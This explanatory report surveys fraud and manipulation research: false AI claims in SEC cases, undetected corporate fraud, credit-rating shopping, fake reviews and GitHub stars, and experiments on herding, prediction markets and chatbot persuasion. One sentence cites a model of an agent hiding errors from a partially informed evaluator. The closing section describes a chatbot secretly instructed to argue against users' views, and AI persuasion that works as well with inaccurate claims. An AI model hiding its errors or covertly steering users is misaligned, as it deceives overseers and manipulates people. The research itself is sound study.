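Enron changed its accounts, its business and its publicity together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the price. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied a much simpler change, companies adopting internet-related "dotcom" names during the boom of the late 1990s. According to Rau's summary, the shares earned abnormal returns (returns that general market movements don't explain) of about 74 percent over the ten days around the announcement.

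The gain was similar for companies with little involvement in the internet and those with a lot, so investors seem to have been paying for the name itself, rather than treating it as an honest sign that a company planned to move into internet business. The study also avoids a weakness of enforcement records, which include only companies that were caught, because these companies announced their new names publicly.

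Similar cases have recently been brought over claims about AI. According to *The First Real Test*, a survey of enforcement cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the SEC's first such cases were against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which settled in March 2024. The SEC found that both had advertised AI capabilities they did not have. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

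Later cases were more serious. Kubient, an advertising company, sold shares to the public partly by claiming that its AI software caught about 300 percent more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the software had analysed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and received a prison sentence of a year and a day.

Albert Saniger raised more than 40 million dollars for Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases. Prosecutors allege that the actual automation rate was "effectively zero" and that workers in a Philippines call centre placed the orders by hand. They also allege that he restricted access to a dashboard that tracked automation and prioritised investors' orders so that the service would look seamless. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. The alleged conduct resembles a model by Lang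 and colleagues in which an agent hides its errors from an evaluator who sees only part of its work.

Other cases involve AI companies but not necessarily false claims about AI. In *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the SEC alleged that a start-up had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors using baseless revenue projections and a waiting list of customers that did not exist. The company and its founder settled without admitting the allegations.

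In April 2026, prosecutors charged executives of iLearningEngines, a listed company that sold AI-driven automation. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the alleged conduct as conventional accounting fraud, although prosecutors said the defendants had exploited investors' excitement about AI. The company's shares had fallen 54 percent after a critical report in August 2024, according to CFO Dive. The report claimed that most of the company's revenue did not exist, so the fall is weak evidence of how much the AI label had added to the price.

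In the name-change study, Cooper and colleagues measured how much a true but uninformative label raised share prices. The AI cases instead concern statements that regulators could check and considered false, and several of these statements were aimed at clients or private investors rather than the stock market. The cases would not include a company that merely mentioned AI more often in its announcements.

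Quinn Emanuel also reports that investors filed 7 class actions over AI claims in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The increase could reflect more exaggeration, more companies selling AI, or more interest from lawyers.

### Estimating the fraud that nobody caught

Aggarwal and Wu acknowledge that their cases may include only the less competent manipulators, since the SEC did not catch the others. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much corporate fraud escapes detection. Andersen also audited about a fifth of large US listed companies. When it collapsed after the Enron scandal, these clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers had special reason to look for fraud among them.

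Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than 750 million dollars in assets. They counted frauds that started before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They assumed that both groups had committed fraud equally often and that the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed every fraud among them. For example, if fraud was exposed at 6 percent of the former clients and 2 percent of the other companies, the true rate in both groups would be 6 percent, and normal scrutiny would be catching one fraud in three.

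They applied this method to four overlapping measures of misconduct. None of them proves intent, because companies usually settle such cases before a verdict.

| Measure of misconduct | Estimated share detected | Companies later caught, average year | Estimated total if one third are detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud detected by auditors | 29% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 52% | 2.6% | 8% |
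| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% | 13.5% | 41% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 47% | 3.4% | 10% |

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that 33 percent of fraud is detected, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. This estimate combines the measures in the first and third rows, because new auditors were most likely to expose those kinds of misconduct. Their main result is that about 10 percent of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, which they get by dividing the 3.4 percent of companies in the last row by 0.33.

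This also assumes that other kinds of securities fraud are as hard to detect as accounting fraud. With the 47 percent detection rate from the lawsuits, the total would be 7 percent. Dyck and colleagues consider that detection rate too high, since a new auditor would be unlikely to discover, for example, that a company was fixing prices.

Two tests were consistent with the assumption that Andersen's clients and other auditors' clients were alike. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent than the others on eight measures. From 2004 to 2006, after the special attention to Andersen's former clients had faded, the two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly.

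The true amount of fraud is higher than the paper estimates if some frauds at Andersen's former clients stayed hidden, contrary to the second assumption, or if Enron's collapse led to closer scrutiny of every company. The paper therefore describes its estimate as a lower bound. The estimate could still be too high if Andersen's clients had cheated more than other companies in ways the tests missed, or if nervous new auditors had corrected defensible accounts.

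The numbers are also sensitive to the data. The first row of the table relies on only 21 frauds. In an earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated that one fraud in four was detected and that one large company in seven was engaged in fraud.

Dyck and colleagues estimated the cost of fraud using two figures from other researchers. A company loses about 25 percent of its market value when its fraud comes out, mainly because customers, suppliers and investors trust it less. Companies with suspicious accounts that nobody exposes have annual returns about 11 percentage points lower than others. Weighting these figures by one third and two thirds gives an average loss of about 16 percent. If 10 percent of companies are committing fraud, the annual cost is 1.6 percent of the market's value, or 830 billion dollars in 2021.

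This total is probably too high for the frauds that come to light. The 25 percent loss happens once, but the calculation applies it to every year of a fraud, and the detected securities frauds in their data lasted 1.9 years on average. Counting the loss once per fraud would lower the annual cost to about 1.2 percent. Both figures cover only shareholders' losses, not those of employees, lenders and competitors.

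## Inflated credit ratings and online reviews

Many investors rely on a company's credit rating, an agency's opinion of how likely the company is to repay its debts, and never read its accounts. Shoppers rely on a product's star rating in much the same way. A rating can rise without any improvement in quality if the rated party picks a lenient rater, raters hesitate to be harsh, or someone fakes the reviews. Researchers look for this inflation by comparing ratings with independent evidence, such as whether a borrower later defaults.

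### When borrowers choose who rates them

Since the 1970s, companies that issue bonds have paid for their own credit ratings. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former chief of the rating agency Moody's, as saying that a bank pays only if the agency gives the rating the bank wants, and can otherwise try a competitor such as S&P. Economists call this rating shopping.

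Shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, each agency's estimate of a security's value is right on average, but the issuer sees several estimates and publishes only the highest. Suppose a simple bond is worth 100, and two agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of their two estimates averages 100.6. For a complicated security worth 100, where the standard deviation is 10, the higher estimate averages 105.6. If the issuer of the complicated security gets a third agency's estimate, the highest of the three averages 108.5.

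If investors take the published estimate at face value and a second rating costs the issuer 2, shopping is profitable only for the complicated security. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why ratings inflation became a problem only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, although issuers had been paying for ratings for decades. Securities had become more complex, so agencies disagreed more. Investors who understood the selection could subtract the expected bias, so the issuer profits from shopping only if some investors fail to do so.

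*The credit ratings game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) allows the agencies to be dishonest as well. An agency weighs the fee for a favourable rating against the damage to its reputation if the bond fails. Suppose the fee is 1 million dollars and a failure would cost the agency 10 million in lost business. If a bad bond has a 5 percent chance of failing, the expected damage is 0.5 million, so the agency calls the bond good. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected damage is 2 million, so the agency rates the bond honestly.

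Bolton and colleagues find that rating inflation is more likely when more investors are naive, because a good rating then sells more bonds and issuers will pay more for it. They expect inflation to be worse in booms, when investors are more trusting and few bonds fail. In both models, more competition between agencies can make inflation worse by giving issuers another place to shop for a good rating.

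### Competition from Fitch, and adjustments to structured debt

Moody's and S&P long dominated the US ratings market, until a third agency, Fitch, took a substantial share. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared corporate ratings across industries and years. They used bond yields and later defaults as proxies for true credit quality. As Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to yields and worse at predicting default.

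Safer borrowers could explain the higher ratings, but not why the ratings became a poorer guide to default. It is harder to be certain that competition caused the change, because Fitch did not enter industries at random. The change fits Bolton's model better than Skreta and Veldkamp's, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all large US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer likes the rating, so issuers have little chance to hide an unwelcome rating from either agency. The two agencies more probably became more lenient.

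Agencies had more room for judgment with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool that are ranked by who gets paid first. Investors with AAA claims are paid first and accept the lowest return, so the issuer wants the AAA portion to be as large as possible. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the AAA portion that a leading agency's main model supported with the portion the agency approved for 916 CDOs.

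The agency frequently gave AAA ratings to a larger share of a CDO than its model supported, and these additions were largest when the model supported only a small AAA share. Griffin and Tang could not explain the additions by the likely legitimate reasons. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the grade below.

Griffin and Tang use later downgrades as evidence of quality, and find that CDOs with larger upward adjustments were downgraded more severely. Downgrades are an imperfect measure because rating agencies make them, and the agencies may have overreacted once the crisis began. But a general overreaction would not explain why the CDOs with the largest adjustments were downgraded most.

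### Ratings that only the buyer sees

A recent form of rating inflation in the United States involves life insurers. Regulators require these companies to hold capital against losses on their bonds, and the amount depends on each bond's rating. In 2021, regulators replaced 6 broad risk categories with 20 narrow ones. For $100 million of bonds rated BB−, the required capital rose from $4.46 million to $6.02 million. If the same bonds were rated BB+, two steps (or notches) higher, the insurer would need only $3.15 million.

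One way to get a better rating is to use a private letter rating, which the agency gives to whoever pays for it but does not publish. Drexler and Polacek (2026) report in *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, that life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold after regulators proposed the new capital rules in 2017. These holdings reached $478 billion in 2025, or 8 percent of the assets in insurers' general accounts.

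Drexler and Polacek found that, starting in 2018, large insurers facing bigger increases in required capital under the new rules bought more privately rated bonds. The effect peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025, after regulators began to demand the reasoning behind each private rating. Small insurers showed no clear effect. Insurers say they use private ratings to protect sensitive information, but if that were the only reason, insurers that gained from the new rules would have used them about as much as insurers that lost.

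Drexler and Polacek measured the inflation by comparing defaults among about 10,000 privately rated securities and about 76,000 publicly rated ones. Each year, 0.43 percent of privately rated investment-grade bonds (those rated BBB− or higher) defaulted, compared with 0.09 percent of publicly rated ones. After allowing for other differences between the bonds, they estimate that private ratings were about one notch too high overall and three notches too high for investment-grade bonds. They found no inflation among riskier bonds. The estimates are imprecise because only 64 of the privately rated securities defaulted.

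Bond investors seem to have recognized the inflated ratings. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same rating, and after Drexler and Polacek accounted for this extra interest, a private rating no longer predicted more defaults. They attribute up to about 0.47 points of the gap to the difficulty of selling such bonds, so treating the whole gap as hidden default risk would overestimate the inflation. The inflated ratings mainly affect the regulator's calculation, which leaves insurers with less capital to back their promises to policyholders.

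These results also complicate the common proposal to change who pays for ratings, which helps only if the new payer wants accurate ones. Skreta and Veldkamp found that having investors initiate ratings would reduce the bias, although it might also cause the market for ratings to collapse. But life insurers are investors who pay for private ratings, and they benefit when a rating is too high.

A second study, by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, reached a similar conclusion in 2026. According to The Royal Gazette, they found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated assets with the same grade, which means the private ratings were two to three notches too high. Loss rates were still below 1 percent, but the study covered relatively good years. Institutional Investor reported that insurers might need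 $45 billion more capital as a result.

The rating agency KBRA disputes this account in *Private Credit*, arguing that the study's conclusion is much narrower and economically more modest than its title and abstract suggest. KBRA notes that US life insurers have about $753 billion of capital. The missing $45 billion would equal 6 percent of that. KBRA has a commercial interest in the question, but the comparison is useful. A shortfall of that size would not threaten the average insurer, though it could matter a great deal to those that rely most on private ratings.

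Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues (2025) found in *The transformation of the life insurance industry*, a Bank for International Settlements report, that 23 percent of the investments of insurers linked to private equity firms relied on private letter ratings in late 2024, compared with 8 percent for other insurers. They warn that secrecy makes rating shopping easier and that most private ratings come from small agencies, which may have commercial reasons to be generous. According to International Monetary Fund figures reported by Institutional Investor, specialised agencies rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 in 2019, while the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 in each of those years.

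Secrecy also removes a check on the agencies, because outsiders can't compare an unpublished rating with the market price. In the model in *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022), an agency has more reason to be accurate when informed trading produces a public price, because anyone can then see when the rating and the price conflict.

US insurance regulators have given themselves the power to challenge a rating they consider unreasonable. KBRA says they delayed the planned January 2026 start, but the minutes of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' summer meeting record the power as operational (NAIC, 2026). The NAIC expects to use it only in "the most egregious circumstances", so it may do little about a bias of one to three notches across thousands of bonds.

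### Employers who don't want to be harsh

Ratings can also rise without any effort by the person being rated. On an online labour market, an employer who gives a freelancer a bad rating may feel guilty, face complaints, or find it harder to hire others. An honest but harsh rating brings the employer almost no benefit, since it is mainly useful to other employers.

This reluctance can reinforce itself. A 4 does a worker no harm when the average rating is 3.7 stars, but future employers read it as a warning when the average is 4.8. An employer who thinks the work deserved a 4 may then give a 5 to avoid hurting the worker, which raises the average and makes the next 4 look even worse. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) presents a model in which this process inflates ratings because future employers decide what counts as a bad rating and current employers are reluctant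 to give one.

Filippas and colleagues studied more than 5 million transactions over more than ten years in one such market, where ratings rose sharply. Workers might have improved, or better workers might have joined, so the researchers compared the ratings with the written comments employers left alongside them. If employers in later years gave more stars for work they described in the same terms, their standards had fallen. By this method, lower standards accounted for at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise, and employers being more satisfied accounted for some of the rest.

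The written comments could also become more polite over time, which would make an inflated rating look deserved. This is one reason Filippas and colleagues describe their figure as a minimum.

A change in the site's rules provided another test. The site began asking employers for private feedback, and employers were candid when they expected it to stay private. When the site suddenly made scores from this feedback public, the scores began to inflate too. Workers are unlikely to have started improving at the same moment by coincidence. Publicity may have given them a reason to try harder, but that would not explain why employers had rated the same work less generously in private. In a later version of the study, Filippas and colleagues also found that private feedback predicted workers' future performance better than public ratings did.

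No worker had to flatter or pressure anyone for this to happen, so rating inflation is not always evidence of influence. But inflation makes influence more valuable, because when nearly everyone has a perfect rating, a worker has much more to lose from a single honest 4 and more reason to beg the employer for a 5.

### Why a score near its maximum is less informative

Suppose a third of workers are poor, a third are average and a third are good, and employers give them 3, 4 and 5 stars respectively. Readers can then tell from the rating which group a worker belongs to, and the rating carries 1.58 bits of information. If employers become one star more generous, poor workers get 4 stars, but average and good workers both get 5, the maximum, and the rating carries only 0.92 bits. If employers add another star, everyone gets 5 and the rating carries no information.

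Rating inflation does damage because the scale has a maximum. If employers could give 6 or 7 stars, rating everyone more generously would preserve the differences between workers, and anyone who knew about the inflation could subtract the extra stars.

Scores can bunch together near the top even when raters are perfectly accurate. A seller who satisfies 98 percent of customers disappoints them four times as often as one who satisfies 99.5 percent. After 50 sales, though, the worse seller still has a 36 percent chance of a spotless record, compared with 78 percent for the better one. A buyer who sees a spotless record can't be confident which seller it belongs to, although more sales would eventually separate the two.

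Ratings can also be inflated when unhappy buyers leave no feedback, as often happened on eBay. Steven Tadelis, an economist who has worked at eBay, reviews the evidence in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*. Sellers' feedback averaged about 99.3 percent positive, but this figure left out buyers who gave none. Chris Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided each seller's positive feedback by all of the seller's transactions. This lowered the average to about 64 percent and made sellers' scores vary much more.

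For example, suppose two sellers each make 100 sales. One gets 80 positive reviews, the other gets 50, and neither gets a negative one. Both have a feedback score of 100 percent, but the new measure gives them 80 and 50. Nosko and Tadelis used buyers' later behaviour as evidence of quality. They found that buyers were more likely to return to eBay after dealing with a seller who scored well on the new measure, which suggests that missing reviews contain information about quality that the published score leaves out.

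### Faked hotel and restaurant reviews

A hotel can write its own reviews instead of persuading honest guests. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, looked for signs of fake reviews by comparing the same US hotels on two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but only people who had booked through Expedia could review it there. A fake review was therefore much cheaper on TripAdvisor, and a hotel's Expedia reviews could serve as a proxy for its true quality.

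Mayzlin and colleagues expected the most fake reviews from independent hotels whose owners had only one property. A large chain gains less from one hotel's rating because travellers already know the brand, and a scandal at that hotel could hurt the rest of the chain. As they predicted, independent hotels with small owners had more positive reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia. Hotels near them had relatively more negative reviews on TripAdvisor, which suggests that some owners were also posting fake reviews of their competitors.

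The effect was moderate. PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews* reports the study's estimates that an independent hotel with a small owner had 7 more fake positive reviews out of 120, and that a hotel next to one had 5 more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. TripAdvisor's response stressed what its users had said about personal service, value and quality, which suggests that they may like small hotels more than Expedia's customers do. That would be an innocent explanation for the extra positive reviews, but not for the extra negative reviews of neighbouring hotels.

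In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas studied the same incentives in restaurants. They collected more than 316,000 Yelp reviews of Boston restaurants, including the roughly 16 percent that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious favourable reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains had fewer of these favourable reviews, and suspicious bad reviews were more common for restaurants facing more competition.

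Yelp's filter makes mistakes, so the 16 percent is not an estimate of the share of reviews that were fake. Luca and Zervas checked their results against businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews in a sting operation and found similar patterns. They had no independent measure of how good the food was, so the study is useful for identifying which businesses have the strongest incentive to cheat, but not for measuring how far their ratings exceed their quality.

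A restaurant with thousands of reviews gains little from one more, real or fake. A new or struggling restaurant therefore has more reason to buy reviews than a popular one, so a platform can't assume that cheating is spread evenly.

### What bought reviews do for a product

On Amazon, sellers have recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. Typically, a reviewer buys the product, gives it five stars, and gets a refund from the seller, so even a review from a verified buyer can be fake. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a study of these groups by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, found many kinds of products there, including some that already had high ratings and many reviews.

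They then followed about 1,500 of these products on Amazon. The products' average ratings and review counts rose significantly while their sellers were buying reviews, but the gain was short-lived. The full study, *The Market for Fake Reviews*, uses a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy to test whether the reviews themselves increased sales. Without that change, the effect would be hard to separate from that of advertising or price cuts that sellers might have begun at the same time. The study finds that manipulating ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

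A study by He and colleagues suggests that sellers mostly used fake reviews to promote low-quality products, although such reviews could in principle help shoppers. Few people buy a new product without reviews, so even a good one may never get any. Its maker might pay for a few to get sales started, just as some companies in the model by Aghamolla and colleagues cut research to show that their troubles are temporary. To test whether sellers were using fake reviews this way, He and colleagues looked at what happened when sellers stopped buying them. Average ratings fell, and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, especially for new products.

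The later fall in ratings is evidence against the idea that these were mostly good products that needed help attracting their first buyers. Later reviews are an imperfect measure of quality, though, because buyers who expected a five-star product may rate a mediocre one more harshly than if they had expected little.

### Fake stars on GitHub

Programmers share software on GitHub in projects called repositories, and users can star the ones they like. Programmers and researchers use the number of stars to choose software. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes a search of GitHub activity from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that gave stars in suspicious ways, such as many accounts starring the same repositories within a short period. The search found about six million suspected fake stars and a surge in this activity in 2024.

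Some people buy stars to make a start-up's product look popular, and others to impress employers. But most of the suspected fake stars promoted short-lived repositories that contained phishing tools or malware. This software harms the people who install it, so its poor quality is not a matter of opinion. A programmer who trusts the star count could let an attacker into a company's systems.

For the remaining repositories, researchers estimated that fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months and then became a liability. These estimates can't show what would have happened to the same repository without the fake stars, a question better suited to randomised experiments.

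### What ratings can still reveal

In Drexler and Polacek's data, bonds with lower public ratings defaulted more often, while private ratings gave little guidance about default. Both kinds of rating used the same scale and served the same regulatory purpose, so the failure of private ratings does not show that credit ratings in general are uninformative.

Buyers also respond to reputation. Tadelis describes an experiment by Paul Resnick and colleagues in which an established eBay seller sold matching sets of vintage postcards, some under his own name and some under new ones. Buyers paid about 8 percent more when they could see his good record. In a study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, the typical eBay seller's weekly sales were growing by 5 percent before the first negative review and shrinking by 8 percent afterwards. These losses give sellers a strong reason to treat customers well, but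 they also make it worthwhile to buy fake reviews.

Better evidence that reputation improves conduct comes from a change eBay made in 2008. Until then, a seller could respond to a bad review by giving the buyer one, which discouraged buyers from complaining. eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl found that buyers' anonymous ratings of sellers then improved. Sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate, so the researchers concluded that existing sellers had begun to treat buyers better. A new willingness to complain would not explain the improvement, because buyers could already give anonymous ratings without fear of retaliation. These sellers were people with accounts to protect, and researchers have begun to test in simulated markets whether reputation has the same effect on AI sellers.

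## Randomised experiments on popularity, prices and persuasion

A comment with many votes may be good, or it may have had a lucky early vote that attracted others. Records of real markets are rarely enough to tell which, a difficulty the MIT researcher Sinan Aral described to MIT News. Experiments that add votes at random avoid this problem because the comments that receive them are no better to begin with.

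### One random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran a five-month experiment on a site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive one false upvote, one false downvote or neither. A false upvote made a further upvote 32 percent more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25 percent on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence, meaning that the final rating depends on which votes came first.

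The upvote changed some readers' opinions, but it also got more people to vote. Most votes on the site were positive, so extra voters could raise a comment's score even if nobody thought better of it. Suppose 10 readers vote on a comment, 8 up and 2 down, for a score of 6. If the upvote attracts 5 more readers with the same mix of opinions, the split becomes 12 to 3 and the score rises to 9, while the share of positive votes stays at 80 percent.

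Readers responded to a false downvote by voting the comment back up, so the downvote did no lasting damage on average. A commenter would therefore gain little by secretly voting against a rival's comments, but could gain by voting for their own. A hotel may gain more from a false complaint about a rival, because a traveller can't check the complaint without staying there, whereas anyone can judge a comment in seconds.

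### A music chart turned upside down

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tried a much bigger push in an online market for songs by unknown bands. An earlier version of the market had 14,341 participants, only some of whom could see how often others had downloaded each song. The choices of those who couldn't see the counts provided a measure of appeal unaffected by popularity, which most rating data lack. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found that visible counts made hits bigger and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly, but quality only partly determined success.

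In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let 48 songs build up real download counts, then reversed the chart for new participants. The most popular song swapped counts with the least popular, and so on through the list. New downloads then added to these false counts. The experiment had 12,207 participants.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered, so the chart did not stay reversed. Popularity became a poorer guide to appeal, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall, probably because the chart led them to songs they didn't like.

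Total downloads fell, so the promoted songs gained less than the demoted songs lost. A site that earns money from downloads would therefore have its own reason to stop bands from inflating their counts, even though each band might gain by doing so.

### Head starts on four websites

In 2014, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues used working websites to test the effects of arbitrary early success. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes their designs and results. The outcomes below exclude that early success.

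| Website | Sample | Random head start | Later success without it | Later success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new projects | A small donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Wikipedia | 521 very active editors | An award | Fewer further awards | More further awards |
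| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 52% got another signature | 66% got another signature |

The petition result was the weakest. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues report in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* (2016) that the original experiment found no significant effect on the rate of signing. They repeated it with 400 nearly identical petitions and varied the number of false signatures more widely. This time, petitions with more false signatures attracted more real ones, but the effect was small.

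Bigger head starts brought diminishing returns. In a further Kickstarter test, 32 percent of projects with no donation from the researchers later attracted a donor, compared with 74 percent of those that received 1 percent of their goal from one donor and 87 percent of those that received 4 percent from four donors. The first donor added 42 percentage points and the next three together added 13, though the 13-point increase could be due to chance. This fits the finding that Boston restaurants with few reviews were the most likely to have suspicious favourable ones.

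A donation also brings a project closer to its goal, so its effect isn't purely influence, although 1 percent of the goal is too little to explain much of it. A more important limit is that, on two of the sites, the researchers gave head starts mainly to good work. They chose Epinions reviews they considered very helpful and Wikipedia editors from the most productive 1 percent. The results show that luck can make contributions of similar quality unequally successful, but not that it can keep a bad one successful.

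### Pushing prices in prediction markets

In a prediction market, people bet on future events. If a share that pays 1 dollar when a candidate wins trades at 40 cents, people read the price as a 40 percent chance of winning. For the candidate, that price can be a reflexive objective. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) note that politicians have often bet on themselves in the hope of appearing more likely to win.

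Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this kind of manipulation in the laboratory in 2006. Participants traded an asset with three possible values, and each had a clue that ruled out one of the wrong ones. Together, their clues identified the true value. In some sessions, certain traders also earned more if the price was high. The other traders allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices were as accurate as they were without manipulators.

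Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, present a model in which manipulation can even make prices more accurate on average. Traders subtract the manipulation they expect, as Stein's investors do, so only the unexpected part moves the price. A manipulator who trades at a wrong price also loses money to anyone who knows better, which gives other traders a reason to become better informed.

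Other laboratory evidence is less reassuring. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about misleading observers could stop prices from being informative. Manipulators' failure to make a market less accurate is also less impressive if the market was not very accurate to begin with. Hanson, Oprea and Porter adapted their market from a 1988 experiment by Plott and Sunder, and *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a larger replication of that experiment largely failed, although markets with somewhat different features did produce accurate prices.

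A market that resists manipulation can still become less useful if people suspect it is being manipulated. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants acting as managers could use market prices to guide their decisions. They relied on prices too little when manipulators were present, and suspicion alone made their decisions worse when nobody was manipulating.

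Rasooly and Rozzi studied the same question on Manifold, a website with thousands of small prediction markets. In each of 817 markets, they chose at random whether to bet the price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5 points or leave it alone. At the time, users could turn their winnings into charitable donations but not cash. No bet cost more than about 2 dollars' worth of the site's currency.

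The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered markets. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. A smaller follow-up used 110 markets with a currency that users could exchange for dollars. It began with a gap of 8 points, and prices in the raised markets were still higher on each of the next six days.

Rasooly and Rozzi use a model to explain why other traders did not restore the old prices. In the model, traders dislike risk and have limited money, so they bet only part of it against a price they think is wrong. In a simulation with 11 traders who disagreed widely, prices recovered about 40 percent of the way. They recovered less when traders treated the new price as information, and not at all when every trader adopted it as their own estimate.

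These results need not conflict with those of Hanson, Oprea and Porter. In their laboratory experiment, honest traders could anticipate the manipulators' bias and had good clues about the true value. Manifold's users had no reason to think that a modest bet was random, and could reasonably suppose that whoever placed it knew something.

The two experiments also measured different things, one the shift in price and the other the loss of accuracy, and a price can shift noticeably without becoming much less accurate. Suppose a candidate has a 40 percent chance of winning and the market prices this correctly. The average squared difference between the price and the outcome is then 0.24. If someone pushes the price up to 45 percent, the candidate looks more popular, but this error rises only to 0.2425. Researchers can detect a 5-point shift across hundreds of markets, but a few laboratory sessions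 would be unlikely to reveal a 1 percent increase in error.

### How easily AI can change minds

A chatbot can also influence people's opinions directly by talking to them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics as a group, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

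The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI about as slow and brief as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims moved opinion more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

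AI was also better at raising money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The participants had agreed to take part in a study and spent a median of 14 minutes on each policy conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly, mostly for purposes of their own choosing. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject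 at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On an index of three questions, the effects were 0.034 standard deviations for the covert persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert chatbot's users had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40 percent of users still never encountered the subject. This low exposure explains only part of the difference between the effects of the covert chatbot and the open conversation. If the covert chatbot's whole effect came from the other 60 percent, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations for them, still less than a sixth of the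 open conversation's effect. Passing remarks seem to persuade much less than a conversation about the subject.

The comparison also favours the open conversation because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

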